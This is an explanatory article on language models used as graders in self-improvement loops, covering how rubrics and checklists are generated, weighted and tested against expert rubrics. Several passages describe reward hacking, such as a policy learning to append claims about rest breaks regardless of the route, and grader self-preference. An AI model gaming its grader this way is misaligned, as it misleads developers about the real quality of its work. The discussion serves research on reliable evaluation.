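# Language models as graders in self-improvement loops: rubrics, checklists and the reliability of their scores

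## The improvement loop and the grader's place in it

A language model produces text, such as an answer, a report or computer code, in reply to a written request called the prompt. For years developers improved these models mainly with examples from people for the models to imitate and human judgements about which of two answers was better. Many developers now add automatic loops, in which one language model produces a *response*, another model (or the same one) grades it, and the grade determines what the loop keeps or reinforces. The language model that scores or compares responses is the *grader*, also called a judge or a verifier in papers. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a common arrangement in which the developer prompts a separate model to grade the outputs of the model in training.

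### The loop in four steps

Suppose a user asks a model to "plan a walking tour for elderly visitors". *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test set for graders, discusses a very similar request. One pass of the loop runs as follows.

1. The model writes a plan, or more often several different plans for the same request.
2. A grader reads the plans. It gives each one a score, or compares them in pairs and picks the better one.
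3. The scores decide what happens next. The loop may keep the best plan and discard the rest, or it may adjust the model so that plans like the high-scoring ones become more likely.
4. The changed system writes the next plans, for this request or for others, and the grader scores those.

When the loop trains the model itself, researchers call that model the *policy*. A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

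In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for calling such a process self-improvement. It must run without continuing human annotation or correction, and each round must build on the results of earlier rounds. A separate teacher model or grader may take part, as long as the loop runs automatically once someone has started it.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that "better" has no meaning in an improvement loop until some evaluator defines it. The survey treats every such loop as a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgement. If the grader gives longer tours higher scores, then longer tours count as improvements in the loop, regardless of what visitors would think of them.

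### What the loop changes

The smallest thing a loop can change is a single response. The model drafts a tour, the grader flags a long flight of steps on the route, and the model rewrites the plan. The user gets a better tour, but the model and its instructions do not change, so the next user may well get a route with the same steps.

A loop can also change the setup around the model, which engineers call the harness. It includes the standing prompt, the tools, the stored memory, the library of reusable procedures and the code that connects them. A harness turns a model into an agent, a system that works towards a goal over several steps. In the tour example, the loop might add the line "check the route for places to sit" to the standing prompt and keep it if scores rise. Such a change lasts, and people can read, edit or delete it. It can also spread to other agents, and Chen, Wang and Qu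 warn that this will happen with a corrupted procedure in a library that many agents share.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces. The effect persists without any added instruction and can change responses to requests very different from the one that prompted the training. A developer can restore an earlier version of the weights, but cannot read them like a prompt to see what the model has learned. The developer mostly has to test the model's behaviour.

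These variants overlap. Some systems adjust weights during use, for a single query, and some use the same scores first to choose among candidate responses and later to train the policy. The variants differ in how far the effects of a grader's mistake spread. A grader that overlooks the flight of steps may spoil one plan, leave a poor instruction in the harness, or teach the policy that steps do not matter.

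### Where a program can check the answer

Much of mathematics and programming can be graded without a language model. A short program can compare a final answer with the known solution, or run new code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on methods for training language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* for training that uses such checks. A checking function replaces the reward model, which learns from human preferences to predict which responses people like. OpenAI's documentation for a grading product it is now withdrawing lists both program checks and model graders as ways to produce a score between 0 and 1.

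Code can pass every test and still be wrong, because the tests cover only some cases. Chen, Wang and Qu therefore rank the available signals by reliability. Formal proof checkers rank highest because by construction they accept no false proof. Next are tests and other feedback from running a program, then learned or prompted graders, and last the model's own confidence. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher, but they call this a qualitative pattern in the literature, not a measured law.

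A checking function cannot grade medical advice. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that a good answer to an open-ended medical or scientific question must be factually correct, complete, relevant, safe and soundly reasoned. Checking a single final value cannot establish all of these. A short story has no correct version to compare it with. A research plan could in principle be tested by carrying it out, but Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, explain why a training loop can seldom do this. Experiments are slow and expensive, medicine lacks faithful digital simulators, and trying out the flawed plans of a half-trained model would waste resources and raise ethical problems.

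Older automatic measures do not fill the gap either. They score a response by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a good walking tour through different streets would score poorly. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered such measures ineffective for open-ended questions, and a rule-based grading program extremely hard to write. People can judge these responses, but this is slow and costs money, and training needs fresh judgements each time the policy changes. Such tasks are common. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended generation, such as creative writing, advice and explanations.

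The argument for using a model as a grader depends on the idea that judging a response is easier than producing one. A model may recognise the better of two stories without being able to write one as good on demand. Motwani and colleagues call this a *generation-verification gap*. Let *G* be the expected quality of a single response from a model, and let *V(N)* be the expected quality of the response the same model picks from *N* of its own attempts. The gap exists if *V(N)* > *G* for some *N*.

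The definition needs a measure of quality, which open-ended tasks lack. In their experiments a stronger language model provides the measure, so the gap is measured by that model's standards. The definition also concerns only relative quality. A model that can pick the best of eight walking tours may still be unable to tell whether any of them is safe to use. Goel and colleagues make the grader's job easier in another way, by giving it a list of requirements that a language model extracted from a published research paper and that the policy does not see.

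### Criteria, rubrics and checklists

The simplest way to use a grader is *holistic grading*, in which it judges the response as a whole, without a list of things to look for, and returns a score or a preference. This takes little preparation, but a developer who sees a tour score 7 out of 10 learns nothing about the reasons for the score or about the steps.

The alternative is to write the requirements down. A *criterion* is one checkable statement about a response, which the grader marks as met or not met. A *rubric* is a set of criteria, usually weighted by importance and often specific to one prompt. A *checklist* is a rubric made only of yes-or-no items. The idea comes from education, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They say criteria should be explicit, organised, separable from one another and open to independent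 checking. Usage varies somewhat, and their survey also covers rubrics that rate broad qualities, such as clarity, on a graded scale. It calls rubrics with yes-or-no items "atomic".

Developers who train with a rubric can keep most of the setup used for verifiable rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes replacing the rule-based checker with a model grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers write criteria for each prompt, the grader marks the response on each one, and the policy's reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

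Writing the criteria is harder than it looks because a request can leave requirements unstated. The stated requirements of the walking tour request are easy to list: the response should be a plan, for a tour on foot, for elderly visitors. The request does not mention rest breaks or accessible routes, but Zhang and colleagues count both among its implicit requirements. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI agents, treats requirements that users expect but never state as a separate class. Technical tasks have them too. In a sample rubric from Goel and colleagues, about half of the items check constraints stated in the research goal, and the rest check features that the goal does not mention.

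A short criterion about rest breaks can also leave a lot unspecified. *REST* (2026), a paper on routes for pedestrians, notes that limited endurance can make walking difficult for older people when they have no chance to rest. Their need for rest varies with pain, balance, chronic illness and the use of walking aids. A plan with a single bench at the end of a two-hour walk would satisfy the criterion "Does the plan include rest breaks?" The routing method in *REST* uses a much stricter condition, a maximum interval without a place to rest, and finds the shortest journey that meets it. A program can therefore check part of this implied requirement, but only after somebody has thought of it, chosen the maximum and collected data on seating.

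### History

Language models have used written principles to give feedback on responses since at least *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which described a two-stage method developed at the AI company Anthropic. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own responses using about ten plain-language principles, and the team trained a model on the rewritten versions. In the second, a model chose the less harmful of two responses according to a principle. The team trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues, who wanted to evaluate chat systems rather than train them, gave the name "LLM-as-a-judge" to the use of strong language models as graders. They described graders that compare two answers, score a single answer, or score an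 answer with the help of a reference solution.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write responses, score them and then train on the resulting preferences. Detailed rubrics meanwhile became common in evaluation, though they took considerable work to write. For HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models in medicine and science using rewards based on rubrics that language models had written. Chen, Han and colleagues date the latest phase, in which systems generate and revise their own criteria as they train, from 2026.

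### Where error enters

Error can enter through the criteria. If the checklist for the walking tour omits step-free access, a grader that applies every item perfectly will still give full marks to a route with stairs. An unnecessary or badly weighted item also does harm because it directs effort towards something the visitors do not need.

Verdicts can be wrong even when the criteria are right. For example, a grader might mark a criterion on rest breaks as met when the plan offers only "a leisurely pace". A grader's *true-positive rate* is the share of truly met criteria, or correct responses, that it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of unmet criteria, or wrong responses, that it accepts. Some errors depend on who wrote the response, as with *self-preference*, a grader's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models.

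Mahmoud and colleagues designed a way to tell faulty verdicts from faulty criteria. They distinguish the *training grader*, whose scores drive the loop, from a *reference grader*, a stronger grader or panel used only to check the loop. When both apply the same rubric to the same responses, any difference must come from the verdicts. If strong graders prefer one response when they use the rubric and the other when they don't, the rubric has probably missed something. The reference grader can also be wrong, so they do not treat it as ground truth, and neither comparison is conclusive.

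Optimisation, the step that selects or reinforces outputs, favours whatever raises the score, including outputs that benefit from the grader's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. This can lead to *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without improving what the developers wanted it to measure, or while harming it. For example, a policy might learn to end every tour with a sentence about frequent rests and easy access, regardless of the route.

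Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy, the score that stands in for the true goal, unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They proved that, across all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random), this condition holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. A real training run explores far fewer policies, so the theorem does not imply that every run will end in hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking by a practical threshold, which is crossed when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. By that standard, a run in which scores rise but quality stays the same is not hacking, although it is in the broader sense above.

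A rubric can also become easier to exploit as the policy adapts to it, as Mahmoud and colleagues note. A grader that made few mistakes on the first walking tours may make many more after thousands of updates have trained the policy to write tours the grader accepts.

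## How language models write rubrics and checklists

A model that writes a rubric must work out what a good response would contain, usually for a request that no expert has looked at. The rubric depends heavily on what the model is given. Some methods supply only the request, while others add a reference answer, sample responses, documents or older rubrics. Each addition fills gaps in the criteria but also introduces material the model could copy by mistake.

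### The instruction alone

TICK, a method that Cook and colleagues published in 2024, is the simplest case. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, the model extracts a flat checklist from the user's instruction. It does this in one pass, and no later step compares or removes items. For the walking tour, the checklist would surely include "Is the tour on foot?", but it would cover rest breaks only if the model happened to generate an item about them.

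Criteria from this kind of method tend to be vague. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) includes criteria that a model wrote for a message from someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit. One item gives credit for acknowledging uncertainty "where appropriate". The physicians' criteria for the same message are far more concrete, such as working with the post's staff to arrange transport and addressing heavy bleeding after the birth.

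More careful instructions seem to improve a model's rubrics only a little. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on nine sets of response pairs, with one response in each pair already labelled as better. Rubrics from a plain request for criteria identified the better response 71.1% of the time on average, compared with 71.6% for TICK's checklists.

### A reference answer

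Gunjal and colleagues gave the model a reference answer along with the prompt. The model wrote self-contained items and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common error to avoid). They used these rubrics as rewards without filtering them. They also trained the same policy on rubrics written without the reference answer. On 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, the policy scored 35.9% when trained on rubrics written with the reference answer and 32.0% when trained on rubrics written without it.

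The model may write a rubric that accepts only one way of answering when others are also valid. One example from their medical data is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends about 150 as a cautious start. The rubric makes "about 150" an Essential item, so a response that argued well for a different cautious dose would fail one of the two most heavily weighted criteria. An error in the reference answer would become a requirement in the same way.

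A reference with little detail causes a different problem. For a chemistry question about boric acid, the reference is one sentence, so the model had to invent most of the rubric from the question. One item requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that the model carried over.

When no reference answer exists, a model can synthesise a "pseudo-reference" and then write yes-or-no criteria from it, as *Compute as Teacher* (2025) describes. Any mistake in the pseudo-reference can then end up in the criteria.

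### Better and worse responses

A single reference response doesn't show what separates a good response from a poor one. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore show the model several responses to a prompt and tell it which are better. The model then writes "hard rules", which restate explicit demands of the prompt, and "principles", which describe the less obvious qualities behind the preference. In their example, the task is to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred response negates the delight, and the rejected one says "I did not hear from you". Both satisfy the hard rule that the sentence must be negative, but only the preferred one satisfies the principle that it should otherwise keep its meaning.

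The same model then judges the pairs again with the rubric in its prompt. Liu and colleagues keep a rubric only if at least half of these verdicts match the known preferences, and they discard any pair with a wrong verdict. This test is weak because two responses make only one pair, and the model may pick the better one by luck or without help from the rubric. The test also reuses the responses that the criteria came from, so if the better walking tour happens to start at the cathedral, the criterion "starts at the cathedral" will pass. For the science and medical data, the preferences came from reward models, not people.

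The team trained a model on the surviving rubrics to write criteria from the prompt alone. The 8-billion-parameter version, paired with a grader trained on the same data, averaged 70.1 across several benchmarks, against 61.7 for the best existing grader of similar size. The rubric writer did less well when Yang and colleagues had a general-purpose grader apply its criteria one at a time. It averaged 67.0%, below the 71.1% for a plain request to a different model, though it scored higher on one of the chat sets. A rubric writer trained together with one grader may not work well with another.

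Candidate responses can help a model write checklists even when they are unranked. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), policies trained on checklists written from candidate responses did better than policies trained on checklists written from the prompt alone, by about 2% on one instruction-following benchmark and 2–3% on another. There was no difference on a third.

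### Pipelines and retrieval

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, combined several of these sources to produce rubrics for about 110,000 queries in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. Several models each propose criteria, given the query, a response to it and written principles for good rubrics. A model then merges the proposals, combining duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, a model uses two of the highest-scoring responses to add criteria for what makes a response exceptional. For example, it might add a criterion about edge cases and running time to a rubric that already asks "Is the code correct?" The team removed samples with abnormal lengths or formatting errors, but this does not show whether the remaining criteria are right.

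They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with rubrics from successively fuller versions of the pipeline. Its HealthBench score was 60.9 when a single model wrote the criteria from a simple prompt. The score rose to 63.8 with the principles and sample responses added, 65.0 with several models and 66.2 with the final stage. When they kept the questions of Gunjal and colleagues and replaced only the rubrics, the score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The last stage may reinforce a bias in the early criteria, because those criteria are used to select the responses from which the later ones are written. If the early criteria reward long itineraries, the two model tours will probably be long, and the new criteria may require still more detail.

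Other methods take criteria from outside documents. Chen and colleagues list ResearchQA, which extracts them from academic survey papers; EvalAgent, which searches web documents; and DeepRubric, which builds a tree of evidence and works backwards from it to the criteria. For the walking tour, the model could use a city's access guide to identify streets with steps. If the guide is outdated, the model could penalise a route that has since become accessible.

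*RubricRAG* retrieves rubrics instead of documents. For a new medical query, it finds the 20 most similar queries that already have physician-written criteria and places them in the prompt as examples, with no filtering afterwards. Dhole and Agichtein compared the generated criteria with those physicians had written for the same query. At one similarity threshold, retrieval reduced the share of physicians' criteria with no match from 56% to 41%, and the share of generated criteria with no match from 56% to 42%. They call the unmatched generated criteria hallucinations, though some may be valid points that the physicians left out. The share of near-duplicate pairs among the generated criteria rose from 12.6% to 17.0%. In one example about childbirth, for example, one item awards 10 points for advising transfer if complications arise, and another deducts 10 for failing to stress it.

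### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a criterion does little to help tell responses apart if nearly all of them meet it. Its method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, keeps splitting such criteria. The following example applies the method to the walking tour, with invented details.

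1. A model receives the request and eight sample plans, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first set of criteria. One of them is "The plan suits elderly visitors".
2. A grader checks each criterion against the eight plans. If more than two plans meet it, the model writes two narrower criteria. Seven plans "suit elderly visitors", so the model proposes "The plan offers a way round every flight of steps" and "The plan names a place to sit at least every 15 minutes".
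3. The method discards criteria that favour the output of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over that of a stronger one, GPT-4o. "The plan covers at least ten sights" disappears if the weak model crammed in twelve and the strong one chose six.
4. A model compares each new criterion with the existing ones and rejects it if it contradicts one of them, or if they already cover 70% or more of its meaning. "The plan includes regular rests" goes, because the criterion about seats covers it.
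5. Splitting and filtering continue until the method has rejected 15 proposals. It then calculates the weights.

Step 2 counts how many plans meet a criterion but doesn't check whether those plans are good. It would not split a criterion that only the two worst plans meet, or one that no plan meets. Only step 3 checks whether a criterion favours better responses, and it assumes that the stronger model writes the better response. Shen and colleagues accept that this assumption can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and they recommend switching the filter off in such cases. For example, the filter would remove a sensible 90-minute limit on the tour if GPT-4o wrote the longer plan.

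The weights come from a bound on the probability that the weighted criteria pick the wrong response from a pair. Let *μ* hold each criterion's edge, meaning how strongly its verdicts lean towards the better response on average. Let *Σ* describe the variance and correlation of the errors, and *w* the weights. In simplified form,

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−(*w*ᵀ*μ*)² / (2*w*ᵀ*Σw*)).

The bound requires every criterion to have a positive edge, which is why the direction filter is needed. If *m* criteria have the same weight, edge and variance, and every two have correlation *ρ*, they are equivalent to only *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent criteria. At a correlation of 0.5, ten criteria count as 1.8 and twenty as 1.9. Adding criteria to a rubric barely helps unless they add different information.

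Measuring the edges requires labelled data, but the method can estimate the correlations from unlabelled responses. It sets the weights in proportion to *Σ*^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. Suppose the criteria on seats and toilets have a correlation of 0.8, because careful plans mention both, and the criterion on steps is unrelated to them. If all three have the same variance, their weights are about 0.75, 0.75 and 1. Seats and toilets together then make up 60% of the score, instead of 67% under equal weights. The correction is modest, and it ignores importance, although the criterion on steps should be decisive for a visitor who cannot climb stairs.

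In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o both wrote the rubrics and graded answers with them. The tests used 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and about 10,200 pairs from PPE that people had compared on a public chat site.

| Criteria given to the grader | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
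| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, weights from a model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Split and filtered, correlation-based weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The grader was less accurate with criteria written from the prompt alone than with no rubric. On JudgeBench, 11.2 of the 17.7 points gained came from adding sample responses, before any criteria were split. The final step raised accuracy from 72.4% to 73.3%, a difference of about three pairs.

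The full method's score depended heavily on which model wrote the samples, reaching 72.4% with Gemini alone but only 62.3% with GPT-4o alone. Correct answers from the stronger model's responses may be ending up in the criteria. The instructions to the rubric writer forbid criteria that answer the question, yet they present "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as a good criterion. The finished rubric for a sample law question states the exception that decides the answer. Such criteria are useful for grading, but part of the gain may come from Gemini's knowledge and not from the splitting.

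The rubrics were also used as rewards. Training with them raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended generation, from 77.9% to 82.8%, compared with 79.2% using unsplit criteria. The headline figure, a 160% rise in reward during training, is harder to interpret because each method's reward was measured with its own rubric.

Splitting can also go too far. One user wanted a sales email as short as possible, but splitting expanded the rubric from 7 items to 30 and dropped the original 100-word limit. The new items require an analogy, case studies, dollar figures, statistics and an outline of the process, and no short email could include them all. Two of them reward the same point about search rankings, so the overlap filter missed at least one duplicate. For a riddle about how many apples are left, the method added credit for imaginative storytelling. Shen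 and colleagues warn that splitting may pick up incidental features of the sample responses, and they rely on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to limit this.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they tested the version with equal weights. It averaged 71.6% on their nine sets, barely above the 71.1% for a plain request. It scored much higher than the plain request on reasoning and mathematics questions from JudgeBench, but on a safety set the score fell from 86.1% to 76.4%. That drop is consistent with the warning about caution and refusals, although the test did not show that the direction filter caused it.

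### Wording, number and weights

Most methods tell the model to put one requirement in each criterion. Shen and colleagues give the example of a criterion that requires a response to identify George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms. If a response does only the first, the grader has to fail it on the whole criterion or improvise a score. Splitting the criterion in two avoids this. Human rubric writers follow similar rules. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), whose method revises rubrics during training, people wrote the starting rubrics using atomic, objective and non-overlapping criteria.

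Specific wording usually works better than generic wording. Gunjal and colleagues found that policies trained with one fixed list for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", performed worse than policies trained with rubrics written for each prompt. Dhole and Agichtein found that physicians' criteria for the individual query separated good responses from bad ones more accurately than broader criteria, which often produced ties. But their test favours specific criteria, because they made the bad responses by having a model follow rubrics for unrelated queries. Specific wording also makes it easier to copy a quirk, such as the dose of 150 or the start at the cathedral.

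Negative items, which penalise errors, have helped little in training, although they look attractive for safety. Li and colleagues got 66.2 on HealthBench with positive items only and 63.2 when they added negative ones. They attribute the drop to graders' low accuracy on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got 37.2% with or without negative items.

The model may also assign negative points to good behaviour. In the childbirth rubric written from the conversation alone, all five items with negative points describe things a response should do, such as not downplaying the urgency. Grading adds up the points of every criterion a response meets, so a careful response would lose points on all five. This may help explain why human-written responses averaged −0.035 under such rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting negative criteria as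 positive ones.

There is no agreed number of items for a rubric. The human-written rubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* average 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert ones. Recursive Rubric Decomposition starts with about 7 on JudgeBench and ends with about 20. *RubricHub*'s principles specify 3 to 25, yet its rubrics for writing and medicine average more than 30. Very short rubrics work less well. When Gunjal and colleagues kept only the Essential items, the score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%. Long rubrics need more grading and can obscure the requirements that matter.

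Weights can come from the rubric writer, the developers or a calculation. Gunjal and colleagues let the model label each criterion, then gave Essential criteria a weight of 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. Removing the labels did not lower the score in their test, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Labels chosen by a model may therefore add little on average, but this result is weaker evidence about the rare prompt where one requirement outweighs all the others.

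### Testing a criterion before use

The filters described so far test criteria on responses that already exist. *Rubrics on Trial* generates new responses to test whether a criterion improves them. The method begins with an empty rubric, and a model proposes one criterion at a time or splits an existing one. Each candidate then goes through two comparisons.

In the first, a model writes a response that meets the candidate criterion and all the accepted criteria. It then edits the response as little as possible so that it fails only the candidate. Another model, the comparator, judges without a rubric which version is better. The edit may damage the response in ways unrelated to the candidate. For example, if the candidate for the walking tour is "The plan includes a café stop", deleting the café may also delete the only place to sit, which makes the plan worse even though a café wasn't necessary.

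The second comparison deals with this by working in the opposite direction. A model writes the best plan it can without a café, perhaps with benches in a park and a break in a library, and then edits the plan to add a café. If the comparator does not rate the edited plan as better, the method rejects the criterion. A candidate criterion must win both comparisons to enter the rubric. The process runs for at most ten rounds and stops early after five rounds without a change.

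To test the approach, Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked models to identify the better version. Models were right 15% to 72% of the time when they read only the rubrics, depending on the model and the benchmark, and 65% to 91% of the time when they compared responses that followed each rubric.

The finished rubrics averaged 79.2% on the nine sets. The best competing method, ChaseTail, which revises criteria to distinguish between strong responses, reached 76.0%. The method scored 76.1% with only the first comparison and 77.3% with only the second. Either comparison alone kept most of the improvement over a plain request.

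Yang and colleagues also prove that two rubrics rank in the same order whether one compares responses that satisfy them or policies trained on them. The proof assumes that training produces a policy that always satisfies its rubric and otherwise differs as little as possible from the original policy. It also applies to averages over many responses, while the method uses a single pair for each comparison. When they trained policies, the gains over rival methods were small. On BiGGen Bench, their three policies scored from 0.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher than those trained with ChaseTail's rubrics.

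The method requires considerable computation, since every query needs its own rounds of writing, editing and comparison. It also uses holistic grading to choose which criteria to keep, so a comparator biased toward polished prose will favor criteria that reward polish. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may misjudge work it cannot verify, such as complex code. On the JudgeBench coding questions, their rubrics scored 68.5%, slightly below ChaseTail's 69.9%, and they suggest running the code as an additional check.

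## How model-written rubrics compare with expert ones

*Rubrics on Trial* uses models to decide which criteria to keep, so a requirement that every model misses will never enter the rubric. Comparing the rubric with expert criteria can expose such gaps. Researchers either compare the two sets of criteria directly, or give each set to the same grader and count how often the grader picks the response that people prefer.

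### RubricBench

RubricBench, the source of the walking tour request, contains 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a human preference. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from existing benchmarks and kept those that a grader could easily misjudge. Some requests have many requirements or unstated ones. In other pairs, the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. The team also kept pairs on which model graders made two or more reasoning errors in explaining their judgements.

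Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. They worked from the instruction alone, so they could not tailor the criteria to the better response. Most rubrics have four to six items.

The main experiment keeps the grader the same and changes only the rubric.

| Grader | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
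| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Expert-written rubrics beat those the models wrote themselves by 22 to 28 points. The gap was no smaller for GPT-5.1 than for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, though newer models may write better rubrics.

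Human evaluators also did worse with model-written rubrics, so weak graders cannot explain the gap. On 100 random pairs, they chose the better response 92% of the time with expert rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on those pairs, respectively.

The difference was largest on safety. Gemini 3 Flash judged only 25.3% of the safety pairs correctly with rubrics it wrote itself, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and 91.3% with expert rubrics. One prompt is a request for a lurid description of a real singer's headless body. The experts' criteria require a refusal, but the model's require sensory detail about the neck and feet, so a grader that applies the model's criteria faithfully will reject the refusal. There are only about 80 safety pairs, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

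Models also took impossible requests literally. One user wanted Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which no program can do. The experts wanted the response to state this limit and specify which cases the code would cover. The model instead wrote criteria about particular software libraries, and its rubric favoured a response that falsely claimed to handle everything.

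Extra computation did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled 4 rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, and repeated refinement changed either model's score by at most one point. Yet two randomly chosen expert criteria raised Gemini 3 Flash to 75.4%. The models seem to have lacked information about what mattered that more attempts from the same prompt could not supply.

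Even with expert rubrics, the best graders were wrong on about 15% of response pairs. In one case the grader marked a response as failing an essential requirement, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another it counted the items each response met, although some items mattered more than others. Sometimes both responses met every item and the grader used a tie-breaker that wasn't in the rubric. Rubrics that state more clearly which items matter most might prevent some of these errors.

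### Missing and extra criteria

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves. A generated rubric's recall is the share of expert items it matches, and its hallucination rate is the share of its own items that match no expert item. A language model judges the matches, and counts two criteria as matching only if essentially the same responses would pass and fail under each. For example, "The plan includes rest breaks" would not match "The plan names a seat at least every 15 minutes".

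Across five methods, recall ranged from 26% to 54% and the hallucination rate from 54% to 76%. The term "hallucination" is misleading, because it includes sensible criteria that the experts left out and narrower versions of ones they included. Length also inflates the rate. Three of the methods wrote 13 to 15 items on average, and a 15-item rubric that contained every criterion from a five-item expert rubric, once each, would still have a hallucination rate of 67%.

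Model-written criteria did less badly on a separate rating, in which another model judged how necessary each criterion was to the request. It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of model-written criteria and 10.1% of expert ones. The low recall is more worrying, although the strict rule lowers that figure as well. When people checked 200 generated items, they agreed with the matching model on 79% of them.

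Rubrics that match the experts' more closely do not always lead to better grading. CheckEval, a method that starts from broad criteria chosen by people, had the highest recall of the experts' criteria on RubricBench. But with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the grader, it reached 53.8% accuracy, while a prompt based on *OpenRubrics* reached 57.8% with lower recall. Dhole and Agichtein also found that rubrics more similar to physicians' did not always lead to better evaluations.

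### The effect of choosing hard pairs

All these accuracies depend on the choice of pairs. In many pairs, the worse response looks better on the surface, so a grader that favours length or polish can easily score below 50%. Experts also have more chances to add something a model missed when requests have unstated requirements. The 27-point gap is therefore an estimate for difficult pairs and probably overstates how much expert rubrics help in everyday grading.

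*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and tested other benchmarks. With expert rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1%, close to the original result. The baselines differed more from the original, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 56.1% without a rubric, compared with 40.2% before. A self-written rubric lowered its score to 51.8%, but across five graders, self-written rubrics made no difference on average.

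On three benchmarks of more ordinary pairs, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with one it had written. When a grader already judges well without a rubric, a poor one has more room to make its judgments worse.

### Learning criteria from human preferences

Sun and colleagues argue that models write criteria that describe good responses in general, whereas graders need criteria that distinguish between two similar responses. Their method learns such criteria from examples.

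1. For each pair of responses with a known preference, a model proposes criteria that the preferred response satisfies better than the other. The method merges near-duplicates into one bank for all prompts, which ends up with 1,024 criteria.
2. A grader compares the responses *a* and *b* on each criterion *i*. The result, *z_i*, lies between −1.25 and 1.25 and is positive if *a* does better.
3. A small neural network reads the words of the prompt *x* and gives each criterion a relevance *α_i*(*x*), which is zero for most of them. Each criterion also has a general weight *w_i*. Together they give the margin *F*(*x*, *a*, *b*) = Σ *α_i*(*x*) *w_i* *z_i*. Training adjusts the relevances and weights to make *F* positive when *a* is the preferred response.
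4. The method finds pairs that it still ranks wrongly or only narrowly gets right. A model writes another plausible but inferior response for each, then proposes criteria to tell the responses apart. The method drops criteria of little use and trains again, for three rounds in all.

The name comes from the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it. For a new request, the method selects six criteria from the bank before the grader receives any response.

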